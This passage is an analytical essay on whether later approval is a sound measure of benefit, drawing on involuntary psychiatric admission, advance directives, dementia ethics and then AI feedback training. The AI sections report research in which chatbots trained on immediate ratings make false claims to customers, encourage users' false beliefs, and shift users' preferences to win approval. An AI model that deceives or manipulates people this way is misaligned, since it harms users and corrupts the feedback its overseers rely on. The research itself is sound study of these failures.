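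The figure of 52 per cent also overstates support for the theory, because some of the 64 patients had entered hospital voluntarily despite seeing no need for it. Among those whom doctors had committed, only 39 per cent revised their belief. Patients who felt coerced were less likely to change their minds (20 of 45) than those who did not (13 of 18). Later agreement was therefore least common among the people the theory is about, those whose refusals doctors had overridden. Some of the patients who appeared to change their minds may only have been admitting doubts they had hidden while others were pressing them to go in.

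The South African study *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* found a similar gap between seeing the need for an admission and welcoming it. Two thirds of involuntary patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased about the admission. Patients with good insight into their illness were more likely to be pleased. The two-thirds figure comes from a scale that measures insight and counts agreeing that one needed treatment as part of it. Treatment that improves insight will therefore tend to raise agreement with the treatment. Later approval thus lacks the second property that made deaths so useful in CAST. The drugs in that trial could not change the standard for judging the outcome, whereas psychiatric treatment is supposed to change the patient's judgement.

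Gratitude is more common in some conditions. The review *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* cites several papers in which many young patients were grateful for compulsory treatment after they recovered, particularly if they had good relationships with their carers and the treating team. It adds that doctors do not usually accept later gratitude as a justification for paternalism, though some argue for an exception in anorexia. These reports of gratitude come from patients in recovery, and those who remained ill or died may have felt differently.

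### Approval rates in England and across Europe

*Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review of studies in which between 33 and 81 per cent of patients later thought that their admission was justified or their treatment beneficial. Most of these studies were small, and their questions and follow-up periods differed. Two larger studies followed.

In the first study, researchers identified 1,570 involuntary patients at 22 hospitals in England between 2003 and 2005. A year after admission, they asked the patients they could reach to rate it from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). They counted only scores above the neutral midpoint of 5 as approval. On this measure, 40 per cent approved.

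The second study used almost the same scale with 2,326 patients in 11 European countries. After one month, 55 per cent overall thought the admission had been right, and after three months, 63 per cent did. These percentages varied widely between countries.

| Country | Approved at one month | Approved at three months | Still in hospital at one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 71% | 86% | 5% |
| Slovakia | 67% | 69% | 61% |
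| Germany | 64% | 70% | 72% |
| Sweden | 58% | 46% | 37% |
| England | 47% | 54% | 50% |
| Lithuania | 39% | 51% | 81% |
| All 11 countries | 55% | 63% | 50% |

Differences in age, sex, diagnosis and symptoms did not account for the variation. The researchers studied between one and five hospitals in each country and interviewed only about 60 people in Sweden at each follow-up, so the table is a poor guide to whole countries. Still, it is hard to know what an approval rate measures when it is 39 per cent in one place and 71 per cent in another. Hospitals may have treated people differently. They may also have admitted different people, since rates of involuntary admission vary more than tenfold across Europe. A country that admits only the clearest cases might well see more approval with identical treatment. Half the patients were still in hospital at one month, when some may have been reluctant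 to criticise the hospital and others may have resented being there.

How staff carried out the treatment seems to have made some difference to patients' later approval. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers ten European countries, found that 57.7 per cent of patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission at three months, compared with 64.6 per cent of other patients. In the English study, each extra point of satisfaction with treatment in the first week, on a ten-point scale, was associated with 27 per cent higher odds of approval a year later. A patient can be treated well or badly whether or not it was right to admit her, and a single rating of the admission does not separate the treatment from the decision.

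English patients who were functioning better when they arrived were less likely to approve of their admission later. The researchers suggest that people who remember a severe breakdown find the admission easier to justify. Another explanation is that the higher-functioning patients needed hospital less and judged this correctly.

### The patients who did not answer

The English figure of 40 per cent comes from a minority of the patients in the study. Of the 1,570 patients, 778 agreed to a first interview, and researchers interviewed 396 of those (51 per cent) again a year later. The 40 per cent is therefore about 158 people. The later opinions of the other 382 who gave a first interview are unknown.

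The widest possible range comes from supposing that the missing people all disapproved, and then that they all approved:

lowest possible approval = 158 / 778 = 20 per cent

highest possible approval = (158 + 382) / 778 = 69 per cent

Among the people who gave a first interview, approval might have been anywhere from 20 to 69 per cent. Sampling error is smaller. With 396 answers, it puts the figure between about 35 and 45 per cent. A study with ten times as many patients and the same dropout rate would reduce the sampling error but barely change the range of 20 to 69 per cent. Including the patients who never gave a first interview widens that range to 10 to 85 per cent.

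Neither extreme is likely. People who dropped out were somewhat younger and more often male, but the published averages imply they had been about as satisfied with their treatment in the first week (5.6 out of 10) as those who stayed (5.4). Since early satisfaction was a good predictor of approval, this is evidence against a very low approval rate among the dropouts. But the researchers thought the true figure might be below 40 per cent. Their data cannot show whether that is right, because the dropouts may have differed in something nobody recorded, such as how angry they were with the hospital a year later.

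The European study lost fewer people to follow-up, but the same calculation still puts approval at three months anywhere from about 41 to 76 per cent of everyone first interviewed, so it is unclear whether most of them approved. Hindsight ratings of AI advice can have the same problem if dissatisfied users leave and stop answering.

The English researchers did not have this problem with their other outcome, involuntary readmission within a year, because they measured it from hospital records, which included patients who had refused every interview. Of the 1,570 patients, 234 (15 per cent) were readmitted involuntarily.

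### Deaths and criminal charges in Pittsburgh

Involuntary admission laws are meant to prevent harm, so one can also ask whether they do. Simply comparing admitted patients with released ones would be misleading, because doctors try to admit the people at greatest risk. A randomised trial would avoid this bias, but *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* discusses ethical and practical obstacles to running one.

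*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) uses a natural experiment in the emergency departments of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A doctor there must evaluate each patient within two hours of arrival and can order up to five days in hospital. Patients generally see whichever doctor is free, and the share of patients a doctor admits varies from 64 per cent near the bottom of the range to 93 per cent near the top.

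Suppose two such doctors each evaluate 1,000 similar patients. The stricter one admits 290 more of them. If three more of that doctor's patients die, and the doctors affect their patients only by admitting or releasing them, then the extra admissions must account for the extra deaths:

effect of admission = 3 / 290 = about 1 percentage point

Emanuel and colleagues apply this reasoning to 424 doctors and 16,630 first-time evaluations between 2014 and 2023. The results apply only to patients whom some doctors would admit and others would release, an estimated 43 per cent of the total. The estimates below are for these borderline patients in the three months after evaluation, with intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

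| Outcome | If released | If admitted | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% | 2.6 (0.4 to 4.8) |
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.8) |

Admission seems to have nearly doubled both dangers it was supposed to reduce. Emanuel and colleagues also found that these patients earned less afterwards and were more likely to use a homeless shelter for the first time, which suggests that some people lost their jobs or homes because of the hospital stay. They found no sign that admission led to more outpatient care.

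The paper is preliminary, and its intervals are wide, with lower ends not far above zero. It also assumes that patients reach doctors more or less at random and that doctors affect what happens next only through the decision to admit. deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, finds neither assumption convincing. The first has reasonable evidence behind it, since patients' recorded characteristics helped predict whether they would be admitted but not which kind of doctor they would see. Nobody can test the second directly, but it is more plausible because a different team treats patients once they are on the ward.

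One of the outcomes, a charge for a violent crime, is also a surrogate for violence, because it depends on a police officer and a prosecutor as well as on what the patient did. Death by suicide is closer to the kind of outcome that settled the question in CAST, though a medical examiner has to decide whether a death was a suicide.

### Setting approval beside deaths

The English and Pittsburgh results are compatible because they concern different people. The English study covered all kinds of involuntary patients, including those any doctor would have admitted, and most of its patients had been in hospital before. Emanuel and colleagues studied first evaluations, and their results provide no evidence about the clearest cases. The county they studied also admits an unusually high share of the people it evaluates, so its borderline patients may be less ill than those elsewhere.

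Even in a single group, a high approval rate could coexist with serious harm. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 borderline patients and the Pittsburgh estimate holds, so that ten more die within three months than if doctors had released them all. Suppose also that 400 of the 1,000 would have approved, and that none of the ten who died were among them. A survey of the remaining 990 would still find 400 approving, so the deaths would raise the approval rate slightly, from 40 to 40.4 per cent.

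Approval also lacks a comparison group. In CAST, investigators could count deaths on placebo, but a patient whom the doctor sends home has no admission to approve of. Researchers could instead ask such patients whether it was right to let them go. Without such a comparison, an approval rate of 40 or 63 per cent does not show the effect of admission. The 11 European rates therefore could not serve as either variable in the regression that medicine uses to test a surrogate, because both variables are treatment effects.

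Patients often explain their answers by comparing admission with what would have happened otherwise. In interviews with involuntary patients in England, a schoolteacher said that without the admission, parents would have complained and dismissal would have followed. Another patient thought that twice-daily visits from a community nurse would have been enough. Neither patient could observe the alternative. Emanuel and colleagues can estimate what would have happened without admission for borderline patients as a group, but they cannot say which individuals admission harmed. In replies to readers of Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), they say that they have too few cases to tell even which kinds of patient fared worse.

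The county's records don't show how patients experienced admission. Patients in the English interviews described police taking them from their homes in handcuffs, neighbours calling them mad, and having to attend outpatient appointments when they felt perfectly well. Someone can be harmed in these ways without dying or facing a criminal charge, and only their own account will reveal it. Even if admission had halved the number of deaths, the patients who resented it might still have had a legitimate complaint.

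The "thank you" theory makes approval the final endpoint. Anyone who accepts this would have to call a policy a success if enough survivors endorsed it, even after learning that it had doubled suicides and overdoses, and few people would do that. They might reasonably count both approval and these harms, as doctors counted both exercise and survival in heart failure, but then approval is only one of the outcomes that matter, and someone has to decide how much weight to give it.

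### Instructions written before a crisis

Stone's theory relies on the patient's judgement after recovery, but the patient also had opinions before falling ill. Anyone who uses endorsement to check a hospital admission or an inferred reward has to choose when to ask for it.

A self-binding directive gives authority to what a patient decides beforehand. While well, she consents to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that, unlike an ordinary advance instruction, the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it, and that a member of the treatment team also signs it. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

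*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 719 (77 per cent) thought self-binding was a good idea and 90 (10 per cent) did not. Of the 565 who gave usable reasons, 463 were in favour, and 89 per cent of those in favour said that illness distorts their thinking.

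The survey has an even worse missing-data problem than the English study, since only 5.6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed it. It also asked about a principle, and most respondents who gave reasons were judging something they had not experienced, as only about a third of them had ever been detained. That share was slightly higher among supporters (36 per cent) than among opponents (25 per cent), which gives no sign that being detained turns people against the idea.

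Of the 65 people who rejected self-binding and gave reasons, 26 defended the validity of their thinking when unwell. They deny a premise of both Stone's theory and the directives, that the patient's judgement when she is well has more authority than her judgement in a crisis. Their objection is strongest early in an episode, when doctors want to use a directive to act before the patient becomes very ill, but she may still be able to decide for herself. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that such contracts usually apply even though the patient will probably still be legally competent when she resists.

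When an illness is episodic, the patient can at least review her directive after she recovers and decide whether to keep it. If she signed willingly, resisted during the crisis and was glad afterwards, her considered judgement was the same before and after the episode, which is about as strong as evidence from endorsement gets. But she may instead regret signing it after she leaves hospital. What the doctors did was then justified according to the directive but wrong according to the "thank you" theory. More interviews would not settle which is right, because we already know her opinion at each point.

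### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

Dementia takes away the later judgement altogether. The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to a medical student to be one of the happiest people he had met. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she might get once she had Alzheimer's. If she then got a treatable infection while enjoying her life, her doctors would have to decide whether to let her die.

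Dworkin thought that the document should prevail. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* explains that his argument depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests concern what makes a life meaningful or successful as a whole, such as friendships, projects and commitments. The two can conflict, since keeping a promise to a friend may be unpleasant.

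Margo can still enjoy things, so she has experiential interests. She can no longer think about her life as a whole, but in Dworkin's view she keeps the critical interests she formed earlier. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* adds that, in his argument, critical interests matter more to how well a life goes, and Margo only ever judged hers while she was competent. Following the document would therefore be best for her as well as respectful of her choice. Dworkin also made a separate argument based on autonomy. *The problem of value change* explains that he thought we respect people's choices even when they choose badly, as we do with smokers, so the authority of Margo's document does not depend on her having predicted correctly how she would feel.

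The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed. According to *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients’ values and preferences*, she holds that doctors should assess the interests a patient has now. Dignity and privacy matter to the wellbeing of most competent adults, but she doubts that they affect someone who can no longer understand them. A doctor who withheld treatment to protect Margo's dignity and privacy would impose a real loss on her for a benefit she could not notice.

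*Demented patients and the quandaries of identity* attributes to Dresser the more radical argument that severe dementia replaces the patient with a different person, whom the earlier one had no right to bind. This would end the conflict, because Margo's document would express another person's opinion. The argument is hard to accept in full, since her family would presumably still regard her as their relative. Dresser's argument about present interests does not depend on it, because one person's interests can also change.

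How to interpret Margo's contentment depends on whether dementia gives people new values or only takes away the old ones. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* describes the view that it only takes them away. If that is correct, her contentment is not a judgement on her document, and she has given only one considered judgement. If she has acquired new values, however simple, she disagrees with her former self, much as former colostomy patients disagree with current ones. Her doctors could study her closely and still not know which view is right, because the answer depends on how much understanding a preference needs before it counts as a value.

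Dworkin and Dresser could agree on every fact about Margo, including how happy she is and what she signed, and still disagree about whether an outcome can be bad for someone who no longer minds it. Asking instead what Margo would want if she were fully informed requires deciding whether to inform her as she was when she signed the document or as she is now.

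## AI advice judged in hindsight

AI developers also have to choose when to ask people to rate an answer, and they usually ask straight away. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically judge answers before acting on them. If someone asks a chatbot which television to buy, the rating reflects how good the advice sounded before the television arrived.

An obvious remedy is to have people judge advice after they have seen its consequences, but two recent studies suggest that this only partly works. In a shopping experiment, later ratings exposed bad advice that immediate ratings had missed. But in a study of real conversations, most people who had come to believe false things with a chatbot's encouragement showed no regret.

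### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain how immediate ratings can reward bad advice. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out. The benefit they expect, given what they now believe, is the foresight value. In simplified form,

foresight value = Σ (person's belief that the situation is s) × (utility in s)

where the sum runs over the possible situations, such as a television that has the resolution the buyer needs and one that lacks it. The hindsight value replaces the person's beliefs with a prediction that does not depend on what the chatbot told them:

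hindsight value = Σ (independent probability that the situation is s) × (utility in s)

The conversation still affects the hindsight value through what the person decides to do, but no longer through what they hope.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to a buyer and an unsuitable one −1. The chatbot doesn't know a certain television's resolution, and 30 per cent of such televisions are suitable. If the chatbot admits this, the buyer expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from buying and so buys nothing, which is worth 0. If it claims that the television is suitable and the buyer becomes 95 per cent confident, the buyer expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and buys it. The purchase is still worth −0.4 on average. Training therefore favours the false claim if it uses immediate ratings and the admission if it uses hindsight ratings. Liang and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a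 measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences of the chatbot's advice, because waiting for real ones would be slow and deliberately exposing people to bad ones would be unethical. A second language model predicts what the customer would do after the conversation and what would happen as a result, and an evaluator sees this prediction before giving feedback. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot's answers cannot bias it in the chatbot's favor, so training does not reward attempts to do so.

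Training also used simulated evaluators. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, stood in for the customers and judged which of two chatbots had served them better. To check its judgments, the researchers gave ten of the training scenarios to people, with 30 participants for each, and the model's choice matched the majority's in all ten. This result is still compatible with a true rate of agreement as low as about 70 per cent.

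In these simulations, training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that customers rated highly but that led them to poor decisions. One version scored 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average value of its customers' decisions was −0.71. When the same model was trained with hindsight, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but the value of the decisions rose to 0.18. When the small chatbot model itself simulated the outcomes, the value was 0.12, so even a fairly crude simulation produced most of the improvement.

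### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people recruited online, using ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with hindsight. Participants saw a list of products with their features hidden and received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They could ask the chatbot about that feature and about the price before deciding whether to buy, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Liang and colleagues calculated the regret rate from these choices.

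The researchers also calculated the true utility of each decision. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the participant paid. If two televisions had 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the more expensive one scored 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77.

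| Average result | Immediate feedback | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer with only the immediate ratings would have found no real difference between the chatbots, because a gap of 0.05 is well within sampling error. The later ratings showed a clear difference and ranked the chatbots in the right order.

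Immediate satisfaction correlated significantly with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not among those who used the other. This fits Prentice's view that a measurement is a surrogate only for particular treatments. Training on immediate ratings adds a difficulty that drug trials rarely face. Nobody designs a drug to lower the reading on a blood-pressure monitor without lowering the patient's blood pressure, but training on immediate ratings selects for whatever raises them, including answers that stop the ratings from predicting the outcome.

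The researchers could calculate true utility because they had decided in advance what each participant wanted. None of the participants needed a television. They were paid $1.10 to spend about five minutes following written instructions, and a decision was good if it followed those instructions. The study's design therefore fixed the final endpoint, which made the experiment a clean test of whether hindsight corrects false expectations, and it does. But the chatbot could not change the instructions. A real customer might arrive with no opinion about 8K resolution, learn to want it from the chatbot, and be delighted with a television they would not otherwise have chosen. The experiment provides no evidence about whether hindsight ratings would be a good guide in that case.

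The mathematical argument for hindsight has the same limit. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator compares two systems after seeing N further steps of what happens, the measured difference in utility is close to the true long-run difference. The error is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the maximum error is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay the same at every step. Waiting longer shows more of the outcome, but it also allows more time for those preferences to change, and the formula does not include that cost.

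People can also miss an error in hindsight when their values are fixed, because buyers learn only about the product they bought. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot presented the $950 one as the only suitable option. The customer bought it and would have found that the racks did adjust. The purchase scores 770 / 950, or 0.81, by the study's formula, but the customer had no way of knowing they could have saved $180. Similarly, a psychiatric patient who approves of an admission cannot see what would have happened at home. In other simulations, the researchers also revealed the missing information, and satisfaction followed true utility more closely.

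### Regret and approval among Claude users

People who use a chatbot in ordinary life have not written down their requirements. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. It looked for three kinds of harm: users' beliefs becoming less accurate, their value judgements departing from the values they actually hold, and their acting against those values.

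A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment. Examples are a chatbot that confirms a delusion, a user who asks whether they are a good person and accepts the verdict, and a user who has the chatbot write every message to a partner. The researchers compare this potential to that of a doctor, who controls what patients know about their illness and which drugs they can get. The doctor could harm patients, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor uses this control.

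Severe potential was rare. In its own summary of the study, Anthropic puts it at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. The researchers call a distortion actualised when the transcript contains signs that the harm happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found actualised distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and of actions in 0.018 per cent (about 270), but none of value judgements.

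These figures are rough, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. A version of Claude rated the conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation mild would also be within one level unless the human had chosen severe.

People reacted very differently to the two kinds of actualised distortion. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another group of about 50, people had adopted elaborate false beliefs, for instance that intelligence agencies were watching them. Some ended relationships or prepared public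 announcements because of these beliefs, and some consequences were lost money and legal trouble, but most people in this group went on believing.

To learn how users rated such conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000, collected between late 2024 and late 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
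|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs of distorted value judgements | Below average |
| Signs of distorted actions | Below average |

The classification partly explains why people seem to recognise bad advice once they have acted on it, unless it changed their beliefs. Regret is one of the markers of a distorted action, so a conversation often enters that category because the user complained, and users who complain tend to give low ratings. Sharma and colleagues point this out. False beliefs have the opposite problem, because their markers include statements like "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that are likely to click thumbs up. Someone who adopted a false belief, saw through it a month later and never returned to the conversation would probably not have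 rated it badly. Someone who was glad to have sent a drafted message would not count as a case of distorted action.

The data therefore cannot show what proportion of people in either situation feel regret. They are also observational. Randomised trials of companion AI and wellbeing exist, but nobody assigned these users to different answers, so their ratings cannot show how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may differ from other users and are more likely to rate unusually helpful or unusually bad conversations. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, but this might only be because better models gave people fewer basic failures to complain about.

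Despite these problems, some clear cases are enough to show that people can approve of a conversation that left them with false beliefs and led them to act against their own interests. Asking them later would not reveal the harm unless they had changed their minds. The researchers could count these cases as harmful because their standard was whether the belief was plausible, not whether the user approved. However, they relied on a language model to assess plausibility and did not investigate the claims.

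No comparable standard exists for values. Among the 1.5 million conversations, the researchers could identify an actualised distortion of value judgements only if the user recognised it and said so. People whose values a chatbot had completely changed would not complain. Finding no cases is therefore what one would expect whether chatbots had never distorted users' values or had changed them completely.

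Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts to invite such answers, generated 32 replies to each, and selected replies using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting more strongly for a high score barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The prompts were unrealistic and the grading was noisy, but the result counts against the idea that training on human preferences must make this problem steadily worse. It also gives no reason to expect such training to solve it.

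### A standard that changes with the advice

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a way to state the underlying problem exactly. At each moment a person has a cognitive state θ, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge things. An AI system's actions can change the person's situation and can also change θ. If θ_T is the person's state at the end, then the endorsement that a system earns is

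endorsement of π = V(outcome under π, θ_T under π)

where π is the system's policy, the rule that determines how it behaves, and V is the score the person gives. The policy appears twice. A system can raise the score by producing a better outcome, or by producing a person who is easier to please. In CAST the drugs could affect only the outcome.

Carroll and colleagues credit earlier work, including a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, with the observation that a system trained to satisfy people's future preferences will tend to change those preferences. In their example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He dislikes the idea, so the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores 100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, the total is zero after two theories and positive after three.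 If it rates every step by his final standard, the total is positive after the first.

They argue that ordinary RLHF resembles the second arrangement, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. An answer can then win by flattering the evaluator, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The resemblance is loose, since comparing two short answers is unlikely to have a lasting effect on an evaluator's values.

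The problem can arise even without lies or absurd beliefs. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to help her find a home, and she gives quiet a weight of 0.8 and excitement a weight of 0.2. Under an honest policy, the assistant describes the available homes, and she chooses a house in a village. Under a persuasive policy, it also describes them accurately, but over several weeks it encourages her to see herself as someone who belongs in the city. Her weights change to 0.2 for quiet and 0.8 for excitement, and she chooses a city flat. Each home has a score out of 10 for quiet and for excitement.

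| Policy and home | Quiet | Excitement | Score by her initial standard | Score by her changed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: village house | 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Persuasive: city flat | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 7.6 |

The honest policy leaves her standard unchanged, so her final score for her home is 5.4, compared with 7.6 under the persuasive policy. Any system trained to maximise her final endorsement will learn to persuade her. Simulated hindsight would not prevent this if the evaluator's values had changed along with hers, because she is not mistaken about the flat; she knows how noisy it is and likes living there.

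One might try to separate the effect on her home from the effect on her. If we judge the move by her initial standard and then add the change in standard,

7.6 − 5.4 = (3.4 − 5.4) + (7.6 − 3.4) = −2.0 + 4.2

The worse home costs her 2 points, and a gain of 4.2 from her new tastes hides the loss. But we could equally judge the move by her changed standard:

7.6 − 5.4 = (7.6 − 3.6) + (3.6 − 5.4) = 4.0 − 1.8

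By this calculation, her home has improved by 4 points. Both calculations are correct, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the assistant found her a better place to live. The then-test for response shift is ambiguous in the same way if a patient's priorities have changed. A doctor can at least examine the patient, but nothing about the flat or the house would show which weights to use.

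The numbers also don't show whether the influence was wrong. The same numbers could describe a teacher who persuades a reluctant pupil to take up music, and most people would call that good teaching. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, noting that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every standard the person could come to hold.

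This also suggests giving regret more weight than approval. If a system's influence tends to increase approval, a user who complains does so despite that influence, so the complaint is fairly good evidence that something went wrong. Approval is weaker evidence because it could reflect either a good outcome or the system's influence on the user. Even regret can mislead, since someone who regrets sending a message that a former partner ignored might have been glad they sent it if the reply had been warm.

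### What the repairs cost

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make final endorsement one of several conditions that a system must meet. They require that

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is the whole course of events, D is the person's dissatisfaction with it as judged from their final state, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would have preferred some readily available alternative. In the housing example, both policies pass. The woman with the house prefers it to the flat by her own standard (5.4 against 3.4), and the woman with the flat prefers it to the house by hers (7.6 against 3.6). The condition would catch the drafted messages that Claude users regretted, but not a change of values that the person has come to accept.

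Kanwal and Tran also require that a system not increase, on average, factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would rule out encouraging delusions about surveillance, and false claims about televisions if those claims affected what customers wanted. It would allow the persuasive housing policy, which involved no lies. Kanwal and Tran intend the condition to cover only factual errors, not moral disagreement.

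They also propose limiting how far a person's preferences under the system can differ from what they would have been under some baseline policy, both in total over time and at any one step. The persuasive policy moved the weight on excitement from 0.2 to 0.8. If w is the new weight, the flat scores 2 + 7w, which stays below the honest policy's 5.4 only if w is less than about 0.49. A limit of 0.25 on the final change would therefore remove the reward for persuasion, but 0.3 would not. We could calculate this only because we already knew her initial weights and how she would score each home, which is the information reward inference is supposed to provide.

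Such a limit also treats good and bad changes alike. Someone recovering from an addiction may need their preferences to change a great deal. Kanwal and Tran recognise that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person's existing preferences are harmful, and suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor instead. The choice of baseline then determines which changes count as excessive influence. Carroll and colleagues examine the strictest version, in which the system must leave the person's preferences exactly as they would have been without it. In most of their examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this rule.

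Judging by the initial self avoids having to choose a baseline. In the housing example, it favors the house, which scores 5.4 to the flat's 3.4, and this is the right answer if one thinks the persuasion was wrong. Under this standard, however, people could never benefit from changing their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A system that used his initial standard would encourage them even if he would later have questioned them. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would turn him back if he changed. Asking him again every few months might not help, because by then he would say he wanted to stay as he was.

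Using a person's initial standard does not stop a system from changing that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. By his initial standard, the best policy is to push him into becoming one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the system keeps pushing because it still uses his initial standard.

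Neither a short nor a long time horizon is safe in general. A short horizon blocks slow kinds of influence, because a system that ignores the future cannot gain from future changes in preferences. But it encourages clickbait, which attracts people now and leaves them disappointed later. A longer horizon would include that disappointment in the score, but it can also reward influence. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that adds up people's ratings as they give them will favour influence over a long enough period whenever the changed person would be more satisfied on average than the unchanged person could be.

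Another approach is to use judges the system has never influenced. One such judge is the person as they would have been without the system. This standard allows for ordinary changes of mind. If the woman's weight on excitement would have risen to 0.3 anyway, the house scores 5.1 and the flat 4.1, and the honest policy still wins. But that version of her never existed, so developers would have to predict her answers and could not check their predictions. Carroll and colleagues add that this standard abandons the aim of helping people improve beyond what they would have managed alone, and that it does not prevent cases like the poet's.

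Developers could instead ask real people who have not used the system to judge its results. These people can at least answer questions, but they do not have the user's values and have not lived with the outcome. Their answers may therefore differ from the user's for the same reasons that the public and patients disagree about life with a colostomy. They may also become hard to find if most people use similar systems. Liang and colleagues' method makes the judgment only partly independent of the system. It keeps the chatbot from influencing the prediction of the outcome, but the evaluator still considers the conversation.

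Carroll and colleagues propose accepting a policy only if every standard the person could come to hold rates it at least as highly as having no system. Suppose that without the assistant, the woman would have found a house with 5 for quiet and 3 for excitement. That house scores 4.6 by her initial standard and 3.4 by her changed one. The honest policy passes because it scores higher by both standards (5.4 and 3.6). The persuasive policy fails because the flat scores only 3.4 by her initial standard. The rule works well here because the honest assistant found a quieter house that was no less exciting. When a person's possible standards conflict more sharply, as Bob's do, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran expect this to be common in practice.

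A designer could also declare one standard correct, such as what the person would want if they had no false beliefs or biases, and use it to judge everything. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the chosen standard leads to good behaviour. But the designer still has to choose the standard, and the person's ratings, whether given before or after the outcome, can't show that the choice was right.

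## The judgment of a fully informed self

Philosophers have long considered judging a person's good by what that person would want with full information and clear thinking. Henry Sidgwick discussed a version of the idea in 1874. It seems to avoid the choice between a user's standards before and after the advice. Someone who believes that intelligence agencies are watching her may approve of the conversation that convinced her, but she presumably wouldn't if she knew the truth. A fully informed psychiatric patient would also know what would have happened if she had stayed at home.

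### Railton's ideal adviser

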